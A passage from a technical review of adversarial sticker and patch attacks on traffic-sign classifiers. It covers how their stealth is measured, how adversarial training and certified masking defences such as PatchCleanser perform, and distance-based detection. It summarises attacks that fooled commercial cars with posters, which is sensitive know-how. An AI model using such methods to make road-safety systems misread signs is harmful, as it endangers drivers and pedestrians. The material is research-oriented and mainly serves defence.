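Researchers often score a finished pattern to show how well it is hidden. *The Outline of Deception* compares its edge patch with a square patch made by Brown and colleagues' method, a simulated shadow, and faint noise over the whole picture. The test used 265 pictures of 53 types of sign, each resized to 128 by 128 pixels. The table gives average scores against the clean picture. A closer match has a higher SSIM and a lower mean absolute error.

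| Attack | SSIM | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 0.959 | – |
| Edge patch | 0.929 | 6.3 |
| Shadow | 0.818 | 19.1 |
| Whole-image noise | 0.783 | 10.4 |

The square patch got the best SSIM score, although it makes no attempt to blend in. It measured 24 by 24 pixels, about 3.5% of the picture, and left the rest untouched. As with the sticker in the earlier worked example, the score depends mainly on q, the share of SSIM's windows that touch the patch. If the picture measures n by n pixels, the patch s by s and the windows w by w, and the windows move one pixel at a time, that share is

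$$q=\left(\frac{s+w-1}{n-w+1}\right)^2$$

With windows of 8 by 8 pixels, q is (31/121)², or 6.6%. Even if all of those windows scored zero, the average would still be about 0.93. The square could therefore have contained almost anything and still matched the edge patch's 0.929. (Other window sizes shift this figure slightly.)

The ring covers less than 10% of the picture on average, but it is long and thin, so it touches many more windows than a compact shape of the same area would. A ring 100 pixels across and 5 pixels wide would touch more than a quarter of all windows. For the overall average to be 0.929, those windows must average roughly 0.75, whereas the windows that touch the square must average only about 0.4. At any one spot, the ring is probably much closer to the original than the square is, as its designers intended. The overall score doesn't show this because the ring affects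 at least four times as many windows as the square.

Scoring only the altered area avoids most of this dilution. Dutta and Zhang calculated both kinds of score for ordinary photographs with a patch covering 14% of each image. The table shows their results for attacks on ResNet-50. The "faint patch" comes from a standard attack that could change each pixel inside the patch by at most 16 levels out of 255.

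| Patch | SSIM, patch only | SSIM, whole picture | LPIPS, patch only | LPIPS, whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' method | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Faint patch | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| IAP | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The patch made by Brown and colleagues' method has almost nothing in common with what it covers, but the whole picture still scores 0.82. The window formula gives nearly the same figure. An 84-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture affects a share q = (91/217)², or 17.6%, of the windows, so the average is 0.82 if those windows score zero and the rest score one.

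LPIPS also dilutes the patch's effect, but less. The LPIPS distance for the whole picture is about a quarter of the distance for the patch alone, although the patch covers only a seventh of the picture. This is probably because a patch's influence spreads in the network's deeper layers.

A similarity score for the whole picture can stay high even when a small patch has been changed strongly. In a test of different patch sizes against another network, IAP's patches scored 0.97 on the patch alone when they covered 14% of the picture, but only 0.64 when they covered 2%, because the attack had to make stronger changes in the smaller space. The SSIM score for the whole picture fell only from 0.994 to 0.992.

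### Comparing different kinds of attack

Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that perceptual measures such as SSIM and LPIPS could put different attacks on a common scale. Lp distances are unsuitable for this because they exaggerate slight shifts and rotations. With a reliable perceptual scale, researchers could hold the visible change constant and test which attack causes the most errors.

Bezirganyan tested LPIPS as a common scale in 2023 and found it unfit. Such a scale has to give the same distance to changes that look the same, regardless of how they affect a classifier. LPIPS did not do this in appliedAI's experiment with control photographs, at least when it used the same kind of network as the classifier. An attack could therefore get a larger distance simply because it fooled the classifier.

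The measures also give different rankings in the sign experiment in *The Outline of Deception*. By SSIM, the shadowed sign is closer to the clean sign than the noisy one is, but its mean absolute error is almost twice as large. The shadow darkens a large area, which raises the error, but leaves most of the lines and lettering intact. The noise makes smaller changes, but they disturb the fine structure in every window that SSIM compares. Choosing one measure means deciding how much darkening is as bad as how much speckle, and that requires evidence from people.

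### Can people spot the patch?

Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of pictures, one clean and one with a patch. Each person saw ten pairs with IAP patches and ten with the faint patches from the standard attack. They could choose the left picture, the right picture, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They picked out the faint patches 94.5% of the time and the IAP patches 4.2% of the time.

Pictures with the faint patches had an average SSIM of 0.94 to 0.96 in Dutta and Zhang's main experiments, about the same as traffic sign pictures with the square patch and slightly higher than pictures with the edge patch. People can therefore spot a patch nearly every time in pictures that score about 0.95, so the score alone can't show that they would miss the edge patch. The experiments in *The Outline of Deception* included no human judges. People might still miss the edge patch, because its changes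 have a different shape and it is on a different kind of picture.

The study of pairs tests whether people can see a difference between two pictures more than whether a driver would notice the alteration. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, most knew about adversarial examples, and they saw the clean picture beside the altered one. The 4.2% for IAP is impressive given these advantages, and drivers, who have none of them, would probably miss more.

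However, this figure applies only to digital pictures. For a printed version, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker, as PS-GAN does, instead of from the surface the patch would cover. The printed patches caused errors in 70% of photographs on average, across five kinds of object with five photographs of each. These patches were ordinary visible stickers, and the study of pairs does not show whether people would find them suspicious.

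### An attack that looks like weathering

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues disguised an attack as rust, cracks, fading and dirt. They trained a generator on 4,529 pictures of traffic signs, about half of them damaged, until it could add realistic damage to a clean sign. A list of numbers called the damage code controls how the damage looks. The attack starts with a random code, tries 30 variations, and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence. It repeats the search with larger variations until the classifier gets the sign wrong or 15 rounds have passed.

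Larger variations fooled the classifier more often and also lowered SSIM. Irshad and colleagues use SSIM as a stand-in for realism, so they describe this as a trade-off between attack strength and realism. But a lower SSIM shows that the damage is heavier, and heavy damage may look just as natural as light damage. A badly rusted sign, for example, is realistic but looks very different from a new one. Irshad and colleagues also set the upper limit on the variations by the attack's success rate, about 98%, rather than by how much damage people would believe.

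They did ask 32 people to rate the finished pictures, from 1 for highly unrealistic to 5 for highly realistic. The ratings covered real signs and three attacks, including one that simulates a laser beam across the sign.

| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Computed weathering | 3.66 |
| Shadow | 1.66 |
| Laser beam | 2.17 |

The weathered signs had an average SSIM of 0.78 on one set of signs and 0.75 on another. Both are below the 0.82 that *The Outline of Deception* reports for its shadow attack, yet people rated the weathering two points more natural than the shadows on a five-point scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different signs and may have produced their shadows differently, but the gap in ratings is large. LPIPS is no better, with an average distance of 0.21 to 0.22 for the weathered signs and 0.18 for the obvious patch on Dutta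 and Zhang's photographs.

Irshad and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the weathering closely matches the perceived realism of real signs. Their statistical test shows that the four kinds of picture didn't all get the same ratings, but it doesn't test whether the weathered signs matched the real ones, and the weathered signs' average rating was half a point lower. The attack also visibly changed about 35% of the picture's pixels, so it isn't a sticker in the usual sense. For the physical test, the researchers printed whole signs with the damage already on them.

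### Posters that look ordinary

Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether there was a real sign of the given type in the picture, and whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker would put DiffSign's posters on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a car to make a detector report a sign that isn't there. Although these posters aren't stickers on signs, the two questions help to separate what people recognise from what they find ordinary. The table shows the share who answered yes.

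| Picture | A real sign? | Likely in daily life? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | – |
| NDD, without the word STOP | 26% | 18% |
| NDD, with the word STOP | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

NDD is an earlier attack that also uses a text-to-image model, and SIB is one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars. SIB and DiffSign did equally well at not looking like a stop sign. Over three times as many people thought DiffSign's pictures were likely to appear in daily life as thought so of SIB's, but most people still thought DiffSign's weren't. NDD's pictures with the word STOP seemed the most ordinary, probably because people took them for stop signs.

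Neither question is directly about suspicion. Ma and colleagues avoided asking whether a picture looked malicious, because the question itself might have made people suspicious. "Likely in daily life" is close to a measure of suspicion, but not the same. A panda on an octagonal red board might seem unusual without worrying anyone, and a familiar mark in an odd place might worry people without seeming unusual.

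In another test, with 100 people, they removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the word, 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector reported one 82% of the time. Without the usual shape, 35% of people recognised a stop sign, and the detector reported one 62% of the time. People relied more on the word, and the detector relied more on the shape. This supports the idea behind the edge patch, which leaves the lettering clear and alters the outline. It also suggests why a general similarity measure may be a poor guide for road signs. SSIM gives a window on the lettering the same weight as a window on the border, although the lettering matters more to a driver.

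Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on commercial cars. They drove two vehicles from leading brands past posters designed so that a detector would classify them as a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. They made ten runs for each arrangement and cleared the car's memory of signs between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the earlier estimate that a car that remembers signs is easier to fool by showing it a false sign than by hiding a real one, but the test covered only two cars on one sunny afternoon.

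### How well do scores predict human ratings?

Researchers have often claimed that an attack looks natural without testing the claim. Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nearly 50 physical attacks in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*. Twenty of the attacks were claimed to be natural or stealthy in their original papers, but the survey lists an evaluation method for only six of those. Five were judged by people, and the sixth was measured with SSIM and a colour distance. The survey lists no evaluation for RP2, PS-GAN or the ordinary stickers that Wei and colleagues placed on faces.

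Li and colleagues then collected human ratings of cars in a driving simulator. Some cars carried attack patterns, and others carried ordinary painted pictures as a control. The researchers varied the background, light, distance and viewing angle, and recorded where participants looked. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, which is closer to a driver's glance than comparing two pictures with no time limit. Most of the attacks still looked unnatural, though this varied with the viewing conditions and with the image the pattern imitated, such as a smile or a dog.

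To check a measure against the ratings, they compared the two rank orders:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_n (v_n-p_n)^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Here v is a picture's rank according to people, p is its rank according to the measure, and N is the number of pictures. The result, ρ, is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If people rank four attacks from most to least natural, and a measure gives the same order but puts the last one first, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so ρ is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2. One badly misplaced attack makes ρ negative even though the other three are in the right order. SSIM may make this kind of error when it ranks an undisguised square first.

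Testing each attack separately can hide this sort of error. Li and colleagues found that MANIQA, an existing network for judging image quality, ranked the pictures within one attack well but rated the whole group as much more natural than people did. It would have misled anyone using it to choose the most natural attack. They therefore tested measures on each group after training on the other six, then combined the results into a single ranking. A network they trained on people's ratings and eye movements kept the groups in roughly the right order. The pictures showed painted cars, so the result may not carry over to signs, but it suggests that a measure of naturalness has to learn from judgements of naturalness. SSIM doesn't learn from human judgements, and LPIPS learned from judgements of similarity.

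### From the clean sign to the training images

All the SSIM and LPIPS scores above compare an altered picture with its own clean original. A defence based on training data needs the distance from the altered picture to the nearest training images instead. None of these studies measured that distance, so any link between it and their scores is an inference.

For LPIPS, the triangle inequality shows how weak the inference is. LPIPS adds up squared differences, so its square root behaves like an ordinary straight-line distance. If x is the clean sign, x′ the altered one and z a training image, then

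$$\Big|\sqrt{d(x',x)}-\sqrt{d(x,z)}\Big|\le\sqrt{d(x',z)}\le\sqrt{d(x',x)}+\sqrt{d(x,z)}$$

Irshad and colleagues measured a score of 0.21 for weathered signs. If a clean sign is 0.10 from its nearest training image, the altered sign could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.60 from that image. The score therefore doesn't show whether the alteration moved the sign closer to the training data or much farther away.

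The pictures in these comparisons also line up perfectly, because a computer made one from the other. SSIM is sensitive to small shifts, so even a clean sign may score badly against its nearest training image, which is a different photograph and usually shows a different sign. That variation could easily hide the few hundredths that a small patch takes off the score.

The nearest thing to a comparison with other real signs is a test in which Irshad and colleagues compared their weathered signs, as a group, with real damaged signs. They used the Fréchet distance, which summarises each group by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, here taken from CLIP:

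$$F=\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)^{1/2}\big)$$

The weathered signs were 25.5 from one collection of real damaged signs and 71.6 from another. Signs from an attack that changes only colours were further from both, at 37.0 and 89.3. Each published confidence interval lies entirely above its own estimate, so the exact figures need some caution. The large difference between the distances to the two collections suggests that the result depends heavily on which real damaged signs the researchers collect.

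Even a Fréchet distance of zero wouldn't mean that each altered sign is close to a real one. Suppose there is only one feature, with a value of −1 for half the real signs and 1 for the other half. Among the altered signs, half have the value 0, a quarter have −1.41 and a quarter have 1.41. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero, but half the altered signs are 1 unit from the nearest real one. To measure the distance that matters for a defence, researchers would have to photograph physical signs with and without stickers and find the nearest training images to each photograph, in both the sign's true class and the class it is mistaken for.

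## Does preparing a classifier for bounded changes protect it against stickers?

Training a classifier to resist faint changes gives it little protection against stickers, because a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than such training allows for. Training it on images that contain small patches with any content works much better, and some defences guarantee that no single small patch can change the answer. But these guarantees are much weaker against several stickers, as used in the best-known attack on stop signs.

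### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training is the standard way to harden a classifier. For each training image, a computer looks for the most damaging altered version within some distance, and the classifier learns to label that version correctly. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

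Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, y is the correct label, and the loss L is high when the network is wrong. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the loss most without exceeding the limit ε. The outer part adjusts θ to lower the loss on that altered image. Nobody can compute the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they pass the limit.

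The images within ε of a training image form a ball around it, and training aims to make the network give the whole ball one label. It can fail because the search takes only a few steps and can miss a worse image. The balls also surround only training images, so a car's new photograph of a sign can easily lie outside all of them, even before anyone alters the sign. The slightly shifted and rotated photographs that Sharif and colleagues examined had L2 distances of at least 15.8 from their originals, while Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used an L2 limit of 1 for pictures of the same size. The training therefore helps with new photographs only if what the network learns inside the balls carries over to them.

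A stickered sign is well outside the ball around its clean photograph. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.8 in all three colours gives an L2 distance of 1.4, which is over the limit. A sticker that changes 48 pixels by that much gives a distance of 9.6. A black sticker on white lettering can also change a pixel by nearly 255 levels, far beyond the usual L-infinity limits.

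Training a classifier to resist faint changes could in principle protect it against stickers too, even though they lie outside the ball. Suppose a network is linear, with evenly spread weights, and can resist a change of 16 levels to every pixel. By the earlier formula, Δ = εn/k, a sticker covering 5% of the picture would have to change each pixel it covers by 320 levels to have the same effect, which is impossible on a scale of 255. Experiments are needed to show whether this training protects real networks.

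### Faint-change training against stickers

Wu and colleagues tested it on LISA-CNN with 40 photographs of stop signs. They added the stickers digitally, in the positions RP2 had used, and computed new colours for them against each hardened network. They counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

Without a defence, the network got 25% of the stickered signs right. The best version of adversarial training, which raised the limit in stages to 16 levels, got 42.5% right, and most other versions did little better than no defence. (With 40 signs, each one is worth 2.5 points.)

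They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

With 1,000 noisy copies per picture, smoothing classified 62.5% of pictures correctly. Wu and colleagues averaged five repetitions because the results varied so much. Smoothing was much less accurate on faces with computed spectacle frames, scoring below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

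The same staged training did work against the changes it was meant for, raising accuracy on road signs from 24.7% to 86.8% when an attack could alter every pixel by up to 8 levels. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training prepared the network for the wrong kind of change. Raising the limit until it covers stickers isn't practical, because accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.7% to 65.6% at a limit of 32 levels, which is still far too low to cover them.

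### Perceptual Adversarial Training

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the ball but changed how they measured it. They start from the perceptual threat model, which contains every altered image that fools the classifier and that people can't tell from the original. Nobody has a formula for what people can tell apart, so they use LPIPS instead. In the resulting neural perceptual threat model, an altered image x̃ counts as an attack if

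$$f(\tilde x)\ne y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

where φ lists the scaled activations of all the layers that LPIPS compares. This version leaves out the weights learned from human judgements and takes a square root.

To check the substitution, they showed people about 2,800 pairs of pictures, each picture for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. The pairs covered seven attacks, none of them a patch, at three strengths. LPIPS based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different". Both measures were averaged over whole groups of pictures, so the correlation is weaker evidence about any single picture.

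Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) then has the same form as ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(\tilde x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Searching an LPIPS ball is harder than searching an Lp ball, because another network determines its shape. The main attack, called the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), therefore turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

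$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

Here z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i. The first part grows as a wrong class's score overtakes the right one's. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows outside it, which pushes the search back in. LPA tries several values of λ for each image, while PAT uses a faster version that skips this step and sometimes ends slightly outside the ball. The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier being trained. If they come from the classifier being trained, the ball changes shape as it learns.

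Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, against five attacks not used in training. Two were the usual L-infinity and L2 attacks. The others changed the data inside a JPEG file, bent the image slightly, or shifted its colours. The table gives accuracy under each attack, and the last column counts only images that the network got right under all five.

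| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Bending | Colours | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Training on one Lp ball gives the best protection against attacks of that type, but PAT does far better against all five types together. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacks and found that changes people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances. An Lp ball would therefore have to be huge to contain all five types.

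PAT lowers accuracy on clean images by about 16 points. When LPA searched the LPIPS ball more thoroughly, the same network classified only 2.4% of the images correctly. So PAT gives moderate protection against many kinds of faint change, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker who uses the same measure PAT used in training.

Laidlaw and colleagues largely exclude patch attacks from their threat model, because a patch may be plainly visible without changing what the picture shows. Patches belong to the much larger set of unrestricted adversarial examples, which contains every image that people and the classifier label differently. Limiting the problem this way is reasonable, but it means PAT's results are not evidence about stickers.

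The boundary is less clear in LPIPS than it is to the eye, because LPIPS dilutes small, strong changes. The conspicuous patches that Dutta and Zhang measured had an average LPIPS distance of 0.18 over the whole picture. Its square root, about 0.42, is below the limit of 0.5 that Laidlaw and colleagues allowed LPA on small photographs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two versions of LPIPS use different weights and the pictures differ in size. Still, some visible patches may lie inside the neural ball but outside the perceptual one, and PAT is worth testing on stickered signs.

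### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues got better results by changing the shape of the allowed change. Their attack puts a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fills it with almost any pattern. For road signs they used a square of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the picture, and computed each attack as follows:

1. Try a plain grey square in many positions, moving it two pixels at a time, and keep the position where it raises the loss most.
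2. Use PGD to compute the most damaging pattern inside the square.

Adversarial training on these pictures raised accuracy on the stickered stop signs to 90.5%, compared with 42.5% for the best faint-change training, but accuracy on clean signs of all types fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. The search is also slow, because the network has to classify the picture once for every position of the grey square. A quicker version uses the network's gradients to pick ten promising positions and tries only those. Training with it gave 84% accuracy on the stickered signs and 95.8% on clean ones.

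The protection extends to patches larger than the squares used in training. In another test, Wu and colleagues put a universal patch, like the toaster patch, at random positions on many types of sign. The table shows accuracy by the share of the picture the patch covered.

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Faint changes | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
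| Smoothing | 95.4% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| Rectangles (quick search) | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% |

Training on faint changes helped somewhat against these patches. But the network trained on squares covering 5% of the picture did slightly better against patches covering 10% than the faint-change network did against patches covering 5%.

Wu and colleagues argue that real stickers should be less effective than their simulated ones, since a real sticker also has to work after printing and from changing viewpoints. That is true of the pattern, but their stop-sign attack kept RP2's original sticker positions. Retraining on rectangles may change where on a sign a network is most vulnerable, and an attacker who searched for those places could do better, so the tests don't give a firm lower limit on the network's accuracy under attack.

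### Repairing the photograph

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, defended a classifier by altering the photograph, without changing the classifier itself. They bought six American road signs and used RP2's camouflage-art method to make black and white stickers meant to get each sign classified as each of 15 other types. They photographed the stickered signs from the front, producing 90 images. LISA-CNN misclassified all 90, 86 of them as the type the attacker wanted.

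The defence alters small areas of the picture in the hope of disrupting the stickers more than the sign. How well it works depends mainly on what the defender knows:

| What the defender knows | What the defence does | Stickered signs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sticker positions | Turns bright pixels black and dark pixels white | 92.2% |
| The attack method | Fills in likely sticker areas from their surroundings | 70.0% |
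| Nothing | Fills in random areas and combines 100 results | 41.0% |

In the middle case, the defender assumes that the classifier's top answer is the attacker's target and that the true class is among the next three. Running RP2 for those three pairs gives three guesses about where the stickers are. In the last case, the program divides the picture into 16 blocks, fills in ten at random, repeats this 100 times and adds up the classifier's outputs, so it doesn't need to guess where the stickers are. Accuracy on clean signs hardly changed in either case. Among older methods, a filter that smooths the whole picture recovered 37.8% of the stickered signs, but it made the classifier misread a third of the clean ones.

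Zhao and Stamm used real photographs, which makes their attack more realistic than Wu and colleagues' digital one, but they chose the block size and number of blocks that worked best on those same photographs, so 41.0% is probably a little high. They also didn't test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the random filling could average over it while computing the stickers, as EOT averages over camera positions, and could put stickers where the defender's guesses wouldn't fall.

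### Limiting the area instead of the strength

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within its threat model can change the classifier's answer, even if the attacker knows the defence. For patches, the threat model limits the area of the change but allows any content inside it. The proof therefore has to rely on how much of the picture the attacker leaves untouched, since the pattern may not be faint.

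Derandomised smoothing for patches, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, uses voting to limit a sticker's effect. The classifier sees one narrow strip of the picture at a time and votes for a class. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and a 4-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge, a sticker 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 strips. If Stop has 26 votes and Speed Limit 45 has 6, the attacker can move at most 8 votes, which leaves Stop ahead by 18 to 14. If the vote is 22 to 10, the attacker could reverse it. With these widths, the leading class is safe if it is ahead by more than 16 votes.

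Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues studied ResNet-50's local features for their defence, PatchGuard. It uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small region of the picture, so a small patch affects only a few features. PatchGuard then discards a block of features that supports one class suspiciously strongly.

Both methods make the classifier work from small pieces of the picture, which lowers its accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this by covering parts of the picture and running any ordinary classifier on the rest. The paper's comparison on the full ImageNet set, for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, shows how much this helped at the time. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the defence provably gives the right answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

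| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |

### A proof with three masks

PatchCleanser's proof is short enough to follow on a "picture" that is just a row of six pixels. Suppose that a sticker covers two neighbouring pixels, and that the defender has three masks, each hiding three pixels:

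- mask A hides pixels 1 to 3;
- mask B hides pixels 3 to 5;
- mask C hides pixels 4 to 6.

Wherever the sticker is, at least one mask hides all of it. In general, if the sticker is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the last, the masks need a width of

$$m=p+s-1$$

which here is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For a real picture, the same rule applies both across and down.

Suppose the classifier outputs Stop for a clean picture of a stop sign under every single mask and every pair of masks. An attacker then puts a sticker on pixels 1 and 2. Mask A hides the sticker completely, so the output is still Stop under A, A with B, and A with C. The attacker may be able to get any output under B, C, or B with C.

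The program first tries each mask alone. If all three answers agree, it returns that answer, which must be Stop because A gives Stop. If they disagree, it takes the mask behind each minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if that answer never changes.

Suppose B and C both give Speed Limit 45. Then A's answer, Stop, is in the minority. Adding B or C to A still gives Stop, so the program accepts it. Now suppose only C gives Speed Limit 45. Adding A to C hides the sticker and brings back Stop, so the program rejects C's answer and returns the majority answer, Stop. A correct minority answer always passes the check, and a wrong one never does, because one of the added masks always hides the sticker.

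This argument holds for any sticker pattern, so it also covers adaptive attacks. But if the sticker is larger than the defender assumed, it may not fit entirely under any mask, and the guarantee no longer holds.

For real pictures, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid. Classifying one picture took 672 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 25 mph to travel about 25 feet. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of ImageNet pictures. They suggest checking only some video frames or processing the masked pictures in parallel.

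### Certified results on road signs

Road signs are a hard case for PatchCleanser. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2,000 GTSRB test images, for a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With 36 masks, the classifier has to be right under all 666 single masks and pairs. Two normally trained classifiers managed this for only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images.

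The failures came mostly from masks over the middle of the sign. On the smaller network, a mask at the edge produced an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks produced a rate of 50% to 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same once a mask hides the digits, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. A dog in a photograph is usually still recognisable when part of it is covered, but two signs may differ only in a small symbol.

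Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. This changes only the classifier, so the proof still applies.

| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Accuracy under a computed patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 93.8% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
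| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The computed patches were placed at random and targeted the classifier without its defence, so a better attack could probably push ResNet-50's accuracy below 85.7%, but not below 60.0% on these images.

The 60% figure is a large improvement, but it applies only to one digital square covering 2.4% of the picture. The two bars that MohajerAnsari and colleagues put on a real speed-limit sign covered about 19% of its surface. Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the sign. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture.

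Other recent work tries to make the proofs more useful or reduce the computation they need. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking, with masks arranged so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, the program returns a class predicted exactly k times. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's on standard photographs. But when the other masks leave the patch visible, an attacker who steered exactly k of those predictions to one wrong class would seem to satisfy the same rule, an attack that PatchCleanser's second round prevents. The guarantee seems to need some further condition on the predictions made with the patch visible, so the improvement deserves some caution.

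*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels, but a car's photographs may already contain a sticker. Repeating the check with the classifier's own answer in place of the true label doesn't help. If a sticker has fooled the classifier, the mask that hides it restores the right answer, which disagrees with the classifier's original answer, so the check fails. *MRCert* allows for one patch already in the picture and another that an attacker might add, which requires up to four masks at once. It achieved 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide. This isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because it covers pictures that may already be under attack.

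A defence can also aim only to raise an alarm, which is easier to certify. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, an alarm-only method reached 74.3% on ImageNet at its best setting. However, an attacker can then trigger the alarm at will, a serious problem for a car with no human driver. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested such alarms against real patch attacks and found that they generally stopped more attacks than they were certified to stop. The gap was wider on GTSRB than on ImageNet, so certified figures may understate how well masking works on road signs in practice.

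### Several stickers at once

An attacker who uses several stickers weakens all of these proofs. In the strip-voting example, one 5-pixel sticker could touch 8 of the 32 strips, and two such stickers, placed apart, could touch 16. The leading class would then need a lead of more than 32 votes, but there are only 32 votes, so the defence could never certify anything.

PatchCleanser can still work against K stickers, but it needs combinations of K masks to hide them all, and the classifier has to be right under every combination of 2K masks. Xiang and colleagues tried this for two patches on 500 images from each of several sets. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 91.2% to 76.6%. The total area was the same for one patch as for two, so the drop came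 from letting the attacker divide it.

With 36 masks, certifying one picture against two stickers requires checking 66,711 mask combinations, compared with 666 for one sticker. Four stickers would require about 41 million. The masks would also hide too much of the picture. If each of the four stickers could be as large as the patch in Saxena and colleagues' test, eight masks could cover up to 63% of the picture, and the classifier would have to identify the sign correctly from the rest. The defender could instead treat all the stickers as one large patch and use a mask big enough to cover them together, but RP2 spreads its stickers across the sign, so such a mask would also hide most of the sign.

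## Can stickers be caught by their distance from the training data?

Measuring distance from the training data can catch many digital adversarial examples when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, but attackers who do know have usually got past such defences. The main experiments used altered image files rather than printed stickers, so the evidence on stickers is indirect. A defence used in a car would also have to distinguish attacks from ordinary graffiti, which may be just as far from the training images.

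### Rejecting a sign or relabelling it

A defence can reject any input that lies far from all the training data, but this works only if stickered signs are unusually far from all of it. Or it can ignore the classifier's answer and give the input the label of its nearest training images. This works if stickered signs are closer to their own class than to any other, even if they are far from every class.

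The following distances are invented, but they show how one method can succeed where the other fails.

| From | To the nearest training image of | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Stop | 0.15 |
| Stickered stop sign | Stop | 0.30 |
| Stop sign with harmless graffiti | Stop | 0.32 |
| Stickered stop sign | Speed Limit | 0.55 |

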